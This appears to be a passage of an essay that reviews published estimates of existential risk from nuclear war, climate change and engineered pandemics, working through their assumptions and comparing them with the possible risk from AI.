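False alarms are only one way a nuclear war could begin. Baum and colleagues describe 14 scenarios, including deliberate escalation from a conventional war and a nuclear terrorist attack that a government mistakes for an attack by another state. They give no annual probability for the whole set because they think any figure would require considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong.

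Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier model by the engineer Martin Hellman, which multiplies four numbers to estimate the yearly risk of a full-scale war from a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that might have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He had no record from which to estimate the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or the chance that this leads to full-scale war, so he used a range of 10% to 50% for each. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, and the 25-fold spread comes entirely from those two guesses. Baum and colleagues think he should have used ranges for the other two numbers as well, since one or five such events could easily have occurred instead of three.

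Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the total chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been more than 50%. The estimate covers crises, accidents and misperceptions, and conventional wars that turn nuclear. A constant risk of just over 1% a year would produce a 50% chance over that period.

Rodriguez took simple averages of several sources and got 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. She warns that both figures look more precise than they are. One of the four numbers averaged to get 1.1% is 2.2% a year, from a 2005 survey by US senator Richard Lugar. The survey asked about a nuclear attack of any kind, and according to Barrett and colleagues, 79% of its respondents expected the attacker to be a terrorist group. Leaving this survey out lowers the average to about 0.7%.

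The figure for the United States and Russia averages three estimates that differ by a factor of 90: Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9%, 0.24% from a survey of national security experts, and 0.01% from a group of forecasters looking only as far as 2021. Commenters on her post suggested a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest number. The result would be about 0.13%, a third of her figure.

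### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a separate sample of 401 members of the American public.

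Opinions within each group varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more and another quarter gave 1% or less, so the mean of their answers would be higher than the median. Forecasters who gave higher numbers cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave lower numbers argued that deterrence has held since 1945, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities.

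The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but most of the evidence for such forecasters' accuracy comes from questions that resolve within one to six months. The experts know the subject better, though most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Neither group has a proven record of forecasting rare events twenty years ahead.

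In 2022, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. That is somewhat above the annual rate implied by the experts' 2024 median, although full-scale nuclear war is a more extreme outcome than 10 million deaths.

| Event | Basis | Annual rate | Risk over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear war | One war in 74 years | 1.4% | 76% |
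| Any nuclear war | Rethink Priorities, average | 1.1% | 67% |
| Any nuclear war | Lundgren | Over 1% | Over 65% |
| US–Russia war from a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 60% |
| US–Russia war from any cause | Rethink Priorities, average | 0.38% | 32% |
| More than 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.25% | 22% |
| More than 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% | 5% |

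The figures in the table are not fully consistent. Barrett and colleagues' median for false alarms alone is more than twice Rodriguez's figure for all causes of a US–Russia war. The forecasts of 10 million deaths should be lower than the estimates for a nuclear war of any size, since a war could involve only one or two weapons, but nobody knows how much of the gap this explains.

The experts thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of 10 million deaths. In Barrett and colleagues' model, keeping American and Russian missile submarines far from the other country's coast would reduce the median risk by two-thirds, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. None of these steps requires advanced AI, and if governments took them, there would be less nuclear risk left for AI to remove.

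New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Both countries are now free to deploy more warheads, which could make a war between them larger. They also have less reliable information about each other's forces, which could make a false alarm harder to dismiss. Williams and colleagues collected their forecasts in 2024, so the forecasts cannot reflect events since the treaty expired. But some participants had already raised their forecasts because arms control was weakening, so adding the full effect of the treaty's expiry to their figures would count part of it twice.

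### Soot and famine

The blasts and fires of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the targets. The danger to everyone else comes mostly from smoke. If burning cities send enough soot above the rain clouds, it can stay there for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall then drop and harvests fail, an effect known as nuclear winter.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modeled six wars that would put 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They simulated how the resulting climate changes would affect major crops and ocean fisheries, and also estimated the effects on livestock. They concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, and that measures such as wasting less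 food would make little difference.

The India–Pakistan result means that a war could cause a worldwide famine without involving the largest arsenals. The war's location also matters less, because soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads globally. But the amount of soot is an input to these food models, so the deaths they predict depend on whether burning cities would really produce that much.

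Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged that assumption in 2018. Their climate model produced cooling similar to that in earlier studies when they started it with 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere. They then simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan, and found that nearly all the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out quickly, so the climate effects were much smaller. Robock and others replied that the simulated district contained too little fuel to represent a densely built South Asian city. The dispute is therefore over how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, since the two sides agree fairly well about its effects there.

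*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is a National Academies committee's review of the evidence, requested by the US Congress. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges, and followed each from the fuel in the target area to the effects on society. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and recommended that researchers run different models on the same cases to find out why their results differ. According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor, the committee also wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

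The National Academies review neither supports treating 5 billion deaths as the expected result of a US–Russia war nor rules out a nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article on the review, describes scientists as still divided. The review also left out radioactive fallout, so even a firm answer about soot would not cover all the harm from a nuclear war.

### Why billions of deaths might not mean extinction

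The famine would cause extinction only if it kept killing people after the first 5 billion deaths until almost nobody was left, but famine becomes less deadly as the population falls because fewer people share the remaining food. Even if food production fell by 99% for several years, the remaining 1% could support around 80 million people, provided it reached them. Some would starve because others hoarded food or fought over it, but communities with their own fishing grounds or farmland would not depend on distant supplies.

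The cold would also be temporary, since the soot would gradually fall out of the atmosphere. Our species survived about a dozen super-eruptions, which cool the climate in a similar way, and had no stored food or modern farming. The comparison is imperfect because soot can stay aloft longer than volcanic particles and few people today know how to live as hunter-gatherers. Still, this history makes it harder to argue that a few years of severe cold would kill everyone.

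The case for a higher risk relies on several harms acting together. Survivors of the famine might also face fallout, epidemics and further wars, and a population scattered in small groups would be more vulnerable to each. Respondents to a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks seem to have taken this possibility seriously. Rodriguez converts their estimates to annual risks of 0.12% for a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people and 0.011% for extinction from nuclear war. These figures imply that about one in eleven of the billion-death wars would end the species. That proportion is high given the arguments above, and the respondents may not have intended it, since they gave the two estimates separately.

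The other danger is permanent collapse. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that survivors might be unable to industrialise again, because much of the easily reached coal, oil and metal ore that was available the first time is gone. He added that they would have an advantage if knowledge of today's technology survived. They could also reuse metal from abandoned cities and plant crops that took earlier farmers thousands of years to breed.

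A collapse could last thousands of years without being permanent. If survivors had only a 1% chance of rebuilding in any century, they would still have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. The collapse would be permanent only if something else killed them before they recovered. If natural hazards carried an extinction risk of 0.05% a century, the average estimate from the survival record, recovery would come first about 95% of the time. Permanent collapse would be more likely than recovery only if the chance of rebuilding were also below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, a century.

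This calculation favours recovery, but it assumes the chance stays the same for thousands of years. Exhausted fuel supplies might be a permanent obstacle, and a small population would face a higher extinction risk than our ancestors did on average. The disagreement about permanent collapse is therefore mainly about whether industrial society can be rebuilt without cheap fossil fuels. No historical case can settle it, because no industrial civilisation has collapsed worldwide.

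### From war to extinction in numbers

The following example multiplies the probabilities of the stages in one route to extinction, a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. The first two inputs come from Williams and colleagues' survey, and the other three are illustrative judgements.

| Stage, given the ones before it | Probability | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills more than 10 million people this century | 22% | Experts' median for 2045, extended at a constant rate |
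| It is a full-scale US–Russia war | 25% | Close to the share of the risk that experts gave to Russia and NATO |
| Its fires put enough soot in the upper atmosphere for a severe nuclear winter | 50% | Judgement, given the dispute over soot |
| The resulting famine kills billions | 80% | Judgement, based on Xia and colleagues |
| No viable population survives | 1% | Judgement |

The product is 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,500 over a century. This is somewhat too high in one respect, because some wars between Russia and NATO would stop well short of full scale. But it leaves out wars between other countries, which would add to the total.

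If the last probability were 10%, close to the proportion implied by the 2008 survey, the result would be 0.22%, or about 1 in 450. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could reach the same figure for existential catastrophe by assuming about a 10% chance that a famine on this scale would lead to permanent collapse. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from nuclear war lies between the two results, and the researcher Vasco Grilo's is far below both.

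No other stage could raise the result tenfold. If a nuclear war were certain this century, the risk of extinction would be about 4.5 times as high, and if the soot were certain to cause a severe nuclear winter, the risk would double. Each of these stages could lower the risk by much more. If the chance of a severe nuclear winter were 5% instead of 50%, the risk would be 1 in 45,000. If the superforecasters' median also replaced the experts', it would be about 1 in 210,000.

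If AI removed this risk entirely, that could offset a risk from AI of about 1 in 4,500 using the original inputs, or 1 in 450 using the higher figure for the last stage.

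## Climate change: model projections and their extreme tail

A nuclear winter would end within years, but warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. It also builds up slowly enough for people to measure it, adapt to it and leave the worst-affected places. Industrial society has never lived through several degrees of warming, so researchers have no historical rate to work from. They instead estimate how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how much warming that will cause, how much natural feedbacks will add, and whether anyone could survive the resulting warming. Climate models give usable ranges for the warming, but the chance that a given amount of it would kill everyone is a judgement, as was the chance that a nuclear famine would kill its last survivors.

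### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, S, is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is the level before industry. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, puts S at 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C. At 700 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3 °C gives 4.0 °C of warming and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C gives 5.9 °C. Warming of 8 °C would take about 1,780 parts per million in the first case but only 960 in the second. The formula leaves out other greenhouse gases, and it gives a final temperature that the oceans delay by centuries.

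Feedbacks skew the uncertainty toward higher warming. Without them, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. If feedbacks return a fraction g of any warming as further warming, the total is 1.2 / (1 − g) °C, so a g of 0.6 gives 3.0 °C. Lowering g by 0.15 reduces the total to 2.2 °C, while raising it by 0.15 increases the total to 4.8 °C, a change more than twice as large.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper calling for research on the worst outcomes, attributes to the IPCC an 18% chance that S exceeds 4.5 °C. That seems high given the likely range, which leaves at most a 34% chance for all values outside it, low and high. For the 18% figure to hold, more than half of that remaining chance would have to lie above 4.5 °C.

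### Lower emissions at the top of the range

The chance of extreme warming by 2100 now looks smaller, mainly because modellers have lowered the highest emissions path. Every few years they agree on a set of paths for the world's climate models to run. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the latest set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judge that emissions as high as those in the old top path, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new paths through the same simple climate model.

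| Emissions path | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old top path (SSP5-8.5) | about 7,600 | 4.6 °C | 3.5–6.2 °C |
| New high path (governments roll back policies) | 3,820 | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| New medium path (policies stay as in 2025) | 2,814 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| New low path (governments quickly strengthen policies) | 673 | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |

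Other projections are close to the medium path. The UN Environment Programme expects up to 2.8 °C by 2100 on current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, gives 2.7 °C and 2.6 °C, according to LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. The UN programme's projections are normally levels that warming has about a two-in-three chance of staying below. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), which covers the same UN report, puts the chance of more than 3.4 °C at 10%.

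Only part of the drop reflects progress on emissions. The old top path is about 1.7 °C hotter than the current-policy path, and Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7 °C of that gap to such progress. The rest exists because the old path was always a worst case rather than a likely outcome. Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the new paths. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the future could fall outside the range of those paths.

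A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits the ranges in the table fairly well. If warming on each path follows this distribution, the chance of more than 6 °C by 2100 is roughly 7% on the old top path, 1 in 3,000 on the new high path and 1 in 40,000 on the medium one. The last two figures are much less reliable than the first. Hausfather's results come from 841 versions of the model, which are too few to test a probability of 1 in 3,000, and the range would not reflect a feedback missing from all of them.

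Even so, these figures limit how large the direct risk can be. Toby Ord once put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, though he has since said it looks lower. Suppose only warming above 6 °C by 2100 could cause such a catastrophe. On the old top path, Ord's figure would require a 1.4% chance of catastrophe at those temperatures. On the new high path, the chance of that much warming is less than 1 in 1,000, so the risk would be below his figure even if catastrophe were certain above 6 °C. Anyone who still holds Ord's original estimate has to rely on warming after 2100, on feedbacks that the models omit, or on serious danger at lower temperatures.

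Estimates that stop at 2100 leave out substantial later warming. On the medium path, Hausfather finds a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150, and temperatures on the high path also keep rising.

### Feedbacks outside the projections

Kemp and colleagues list several feedbacks that models often omit, including greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost and carbon from drought and fire in the Amazon. Land and oceans also absorb part of what people emit, but TRT World's *World headed for 2.6°C warming as countries miss climate goals* (2025) reports research finding that climate change weakened these carbon sinks by about 15% over a decade. Most of the new model runs will calculate the concentration of carbon dioxide from emissions, whereas earlier runs took the concentration as given. The new runs' range of warming should therefore include more of the uncertainty about these feedbacks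 and sinks.

Low clouds could have a much larger effect. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which stratocumulus clouds, which reflect sunlight into space, break up abruptly and add about 8 °C of warming. They wrote in 2022 that carbon dioxide could approach the concentration needed for this by the end of the century. The new high-emissions path has half the emissions of the old one, so the risk is now mainly in later centuries, unless other feedbacks release a lot of carbon.

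Ice sheets respond slowly to warming. In modelling that Kemp and colleagues cite, about 2 °C of warming triggers the irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet. At 6 °C to 9 °C, ice loss from East Antarctica could eventually raise sea level by more than 40 metres. That would flood many of the world's largest cities, but slowly enough for people to move inland.

### Runaway warming and unsurvivable heat

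A runaway greenhouse would kill everyone. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and beyond some point this feedback would continue until the oceans had evaporated. In a moist greenhouse, the planet would settle at a much higher temperature with its oceans still in place, and water would gradually escape to space from the upper atmosphere. Kemp and colleagues warn that cloud feedbacks might trigger sudden and irreversible warming, citing a study of the moist greenhouse by Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke, but they call such effects largely speculative.

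Earth's past is some evidence that the threshold is not close. Under the IPCC's worst-case scenarios, temperatures would return by the 22nd century to levels last seen in the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago. The planet cooled after the Eocene with its oceans and mammals intact. The comparison is imperfect because the Sun is slightly brighter now and people are releasing carbon at a rate that Kemp and colleagues call geologically unprecedented.

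Heat can kill people well before either state. The body cools itself by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate. Physiologists have commonly put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of about 35 °C. Several hours at that level would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade, and the practical limit is probably lower. Populated parts of South and southwest Asia are among the places most at risk.

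Kemp and colleagues map a cruder measure, an average annual temperature above 29 °C. About 30 million people now live in such conditions, which cover 0.8% of the world's land, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Around 2 billion people would live in them by 2070 if emissions and population follow a fairly high path. The IPCC estimates that 50% to 75% of the world's population could be exposed to life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century.

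Many of those people would survive by finding shelter or cooling, or by moving away. Extinction would require unsurvivable conditions everywhere, including places that are now too cold for most people. A region that averages −5 °C today could warm by 15 °C and still be cooler than the roughly 13 °C at which human populations have historically been densest. Poor soils would limit farming in much of the far north, but a small surviving population would not need much land.

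The evidence on food also falls well short of showing that climate change could cause extinction. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, where the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Losses like these could starve people who cannot afford higher prices. But even the 99% loss considered for nuclear winter would leave enough food for around 80 million people.

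### *Climate Endgame* and Halstead's report

Halstead (2022), in *Climate change & longtermism*, examines how warming might cause extinction and finds the risk low. He argues that warming above 6 °C is less likely than researchers once thought, that even extreme warming would not destroy world agriculture, and that the known tipping points would not cause human extinction. He still expects large harms to the poorest countries. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* reports his conclusion that the odds of extinction are "very near zero" and notes that 19 experts reviewed the work.

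*Climate Endgame*, published the same year, gives no probability of extinction. Kemp and colleagues argue that collapse and extinction are "dangerously underexplored". They cite an analysis which found that IPCC reports give too little coverage to warming of 3 °C or more, given how likely it is. They define an extinction threat as a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could meet that definition by making wars or epidemics worse, even if heat and hunger alone could never kill everyone. Much of what they fear is therefore compatible with Halstead's low figure for direct risk.

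They differ more over what to conclude from limited research. Halstead goes through the mechanisms and finds none that leads to extinction. That method could miss a combination, such as a simultaneous crop failure, epidemic and financial crisis, and Kemp and colleagues think crises usually spread through such combinations. But their paper is mostly a research agenda, and it does not show how a cascade of crises would kill the last few thousand people, as an extinction estimate must.

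Evidence since 2022 has weakened one part of Kemp and colleagues' case. They wrote that cumulative emissions to date most closely matched the old highest-emissions path, though they added that this might not continue. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* finds that emissions in recent years have largely followed a middle path. But Kemp and colleagues set their threshold for "extreme" climate change at only 3 °C by 2100, and under the same lognormal assumption the current-policy path has about a 40% chance of passing it. Their argument depends more on how fragile societies would be at 3 °C than on whether the world reaches 6 °C, so the lower emissions paths do little to weaken it.

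The IPCC has never published a probability of human extinction, so it does not settle the disagreement. It assesses existing research, and Kemp and colleagues report that it had very few papers on catastrophic scenarios to assess. None of the 14 special reports it had published by 2022 covered the subject. The panel rates five broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and irreversible changes, as high or very high at 2 °C to 3 °C of warming. Those ratings describe severe harm but don't measure the chance of extinction. António Guterres called climate change an "existential threat" as UN secretary-general, though people sometimes attribute the phrase to climate science.

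### Counting wars and state failures once

Climate change could add to existential risk indirectly, if failed harvests and migration brought down governments or pushed states into war. Kemp and colleagues mapped today's fragile states against the areas that extreme heat would reach by about 2070 and found a striking overlap. Their map also shows the capitals of nuclear-armed states. They call this a rough proxy, because the index they used measures only present fragility, and they describe the link between climate and conflict as complicated. Historians have connected fairly small regional climate changes to the collapse of earlier societies, but those societies lacked modern trade and transport, which can relieve a local shortage and also spread a crisis.

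Attempts to limit warming might create another indirect risk. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war interrupted the spraying, the suppressed warming would return abruptly. An analysis that Kemp and colleagues cite concludes that spraying could improve the median outcome while making the worst outcomes worse.

A table of risks should count each of these catastrophes once. Williams and colleagues surveyed nuclear experts, who estimated deaths from nuclear weapons whatever the cause of the war, so their answers should already include wars that drought or migration helped to start. Adding a climate estimate that includes the same wars would count them twice.

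Suppose, for illustration, that the existential risk over a century is 0.2% from nuclear war, 1% from disease and 0.01% from the direct effects of warming, and that climate stress contributes to a fifth of the risk from war and disease. The total is 1.21%. Counting that fifth again under climate change would raise the total to 1.45%. If AI could remove half of the background risk, this double counting would raise the break-even AI risk from 0.61% to 0.73%, and an AI risk of 0.7% would wrongly appear to be below break-even.

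Some estimates of the chance of war are too low because they leave out climate stress. A rate based on the decades since 1945, for example, includes no evidence from a world 3 °C warmer. Correcting this means raising the estimated chance of war, so the extra risk is counted under nuclear war rather than climate change.

The same applies to what Kemp and colleagues call latent risk, the possibility that a damaged climate would make it harder to recover from some other disaster. The last stage of the nuclear example was a 1% chance that no viable population survives the famine. If a hotter climate raised that to 1.5%, the extinction risk from a US–Russia war over the century would rise from about 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 3,000.

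## Engineered pandemics: scaling laws, laboratory records and scenarios

No engineered pandemic has been confirmed, so researchers can't check their risk estimates against past cases the way climate researchers can check their models against measured warming. Yet engineered disease usually makes up most of the estimated existential risk from named causes other than AI. Toby Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 30. He gave 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, so engineered disease accounts for about 94% of the four together. For anyone who accepts figures like these, the main reason to want AI for protection is that it could prevent engineered pandemics.

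Secrecy makes the estimates hard to check. Governments hide weapons programmes, and researchers who worry about engineered disease often keep their reasoning private to avoid giving attackers ideas. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a critique of Ord's figures, Thorstad (2023) complains that it was hard to get people who believe the risk is high to explain what the threat is supposed to be.

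### Weapons programmes, attacks and accidents

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reviews the historical record before estimating the risk of extinction. The histories it uses list state biological weapons programmes in 11 countries during the twentieth century, with at least one active in most years. Programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union continued after the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in 1975, and South Africa started one in 1981. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the US State Department believes Russia and North Korea have active offensive programmes.

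States have used biological weapons much less often than they have developed them. There were 18 known or possible cases of use in 85 years, or about one every five years. Many of them took place during the world wars, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved the rate to 10% a year. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused 330 casualties on average, but one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, roughly one in 75,000 of the world's population at the time.

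Criminals and terrorists have killed far fewer. One review found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which caused one death. It also found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 were deadly, killing five people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon and failed, then killed 22 people with chemical weapons.

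Accidents in the Soviet weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height, caused lethal outbreaks of both smallpox and anthrax. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. A government would have little reason to use a contagious weapon that could spread to its own people, but it might still build one and lose control of it. Any count of escapes is probably too low, since secret programmes don't publish their accidents.

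### Three estimates of extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then estimated the risk of extinction in three ways, and they describe the estimates as initial guesses. The first used the 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks that also asked about nuclear war. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The survey asked directly about the risk of extinction, but it was informal, and nobody had tested the respondents' judgement or corrected for who chose to answer.

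Their second approach started with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that American research on potentially pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about equally dangerous, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gave a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016% to 0.8%. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to existential catastrophe.

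The third approach used power laws, which describe how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, earlier research suggested that about 1 attack in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would lead to extinction. For war, they assumed that a new one starts every two years and that 1 in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They guessed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of those wars, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

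| Approach | Calculation | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Median answer | 1 in 50 (by 2100) |
| Laboratory research, higher accident rate | 0.8% a year × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Laboratory research, lower accident rate | 0.016% a year × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 625,000 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 attack a year × 1 in 71,000 × 10% | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | 0.5 wars a year × 1 in 10,000 × 10% × 10% | About 1 in 20,000 |

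The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. (The paper's table starts the survey's range at 0.05%, but that was the median answer for natural pandemics.) If AI could remove half of the risk from engineered disease, that benefit would justify an AI risk of about 1 in 100 using the survey figure, or about 1 in 14,000 using the terrorism figure.

Most of the gap between the survey and the laboratory estimate comes from the assumption that 1 pandemic in 10,000 leads to existential catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this number "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative. The higher accident rate gives an expected 0.8 pandemics a century, so about 1 in 40 would have to end humanity to match the survey's 2%. At the lower accident rate, the laboratory estimate could not reach 2% even if every pandemic killed everyone, because the chance of a pandemic is only 1.6%.

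The laboratory estimate also covers only part of the danger. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that well-intentioned research on modified viruses could not do much more damage than a natural pandemic, because the scientists are trying to learn what nature might produce. The post attributes about 5% of the catastrophic risk to accidents of all kinds by well-intentioned people, though it says its breakdown rests largely on "vibes and heuristics". On that view, accident rates are the best data available on one of the smaller sources of risk.

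Another difference is that survey respondents could allow for technology that didn't yet exist, whereas the laboratory and power-law estimates depend on past or present rates continuing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that these estimates leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1% to 3% in our lifetimes, which is close to the survey's estimate and far above the estimates he had published eight years earlier.

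### Extending a power law

In a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. If every attack in the record kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills x people or more is

x^(−α)

where α, the exponent, sets how fast large attacks become rare. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 0.5 for terrorism, which makes an attack about 3.2 times rarer for every tenfold rise in deaths. One attack in 10 would then kill at least 100 people, and one in 100 would kill at least 10,000. They used 0.41 for war, which makes very large wars somewhat more common relative to small ones.

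Power laws fit many records of wars and terrorist attacks reasonably well, with exponents so low that a few huge events cause most of the deaths. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, caused most of the deaths in the history of terrorism in the United States. A long run of minor incidents is therefore weak evidence that a huge one won't happen. But estimating how often an attack would kill billions requires extending the curve to events about a million times larger than any in the terrorism record, which magnifies small errors.

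The estimate for the largest attacks depends heavily on the exponent. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the share of attacks with at least 1,000 victims would fall from 1 in 32 to 1 in 63. Among 42 recorded incidents, one would expect 1.3 attacks of that size with an exponent of 0.5 and 0.7 with an exponent of 0.6, so the record could hardly be used to distinguish the two. At 5 billion deaths, however, the higher exponent makes the estimate about nine times lower.

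Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and apply a curve on which every attack kills someone, but only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorism incidents killed anyone. Using the rate of deadly attacks would cut their terrorism estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 1 in 300,000 a century. They also seem to mix deaths with injuries, since their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, and nearly all of its victims survived.

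Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones is also difficult because they may work differently. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the number of victims depends on how much an attacker can distribute. An attack that killed billions would have to use a contagious disease, whose toll would depend on how it spread and how people responded. The same doubt applied to super-eruptions, but the researchers who studied those extended their curve only slightly beyond well-recorded sizes. A simple power law also has no upper limit, so it would assign some probability to an attack that killed more people than exist.

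The type of curve can change the answer even more than the exponent. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, another EA Forum post, used historical war deaths to derive an extinction risk far below earlier estimates. A researcher whose estimates it criticised conceded that they had been too high, but thought the new figure was so "infinitesimally small" that something must have gone wrong. Both sides relied on the history of war, which contains no event close to extinction.

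The two calculations in the 2017 paper are also hard to reconcile. Gryphon estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus would kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If every laboratory pandemic killed at least 4 million people, and death tolls above that followed the terrorism curve, about 1 in 35 would kill more than 5 billion. If each of those had a 10% chance of causing extinction, 1 laboratory pandemic in 350 would end humanity, rather than 1 in 10,000. That would raise the laboratory estimate to between 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 440 a century. There is no good reason to think pandemics follow the terrorism curve, but the 1 in 10,000 figure is no better supported.

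### What design could change

Evolution tends to limit how dangerous a natural disease becomes, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that some diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated and others have reached nearly every community on Earth, but no known disease does both. Someone designing a pathogen could aim for both, even though natural selection works against the combination, so the long survival of our species puts no upper limit on the risk from engineered disease.

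The number of people able to make a catastrophic pathogen is also likely to grow. Ord notes that the cost of reading a genome had fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007, though reading genes is much easier than designing a working organism. If 1,000 people could make such a pathogen and one person in a million would want to, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 would want to is about 0.1%. If a million people could make one, the chance is about 63%. This calculation assumes that willingness is as common among people with the skills as among everyone else, but years of training and work alongside colleagues may filter out many dangerous people. AI could shorten that training, although Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence behind the strongest warnings as limited.

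The case for a low figure starts with the obstacles to killing everyone. A disease would have to reach isolated communities, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat both medicine and quarantine. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. The same loss worldwide would leave about 160 million people alive. Societies also respond once they notice an outbreak. Thorstad cites an estimate that public-health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, long before there was a vaccine.

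These defences are not independent. A designer who wanted to kill everyone would try to defeat several at once, and might release more than one disease. Multiplying together each defence's small chance of failure, as if they failed separately, would understate the total risk.

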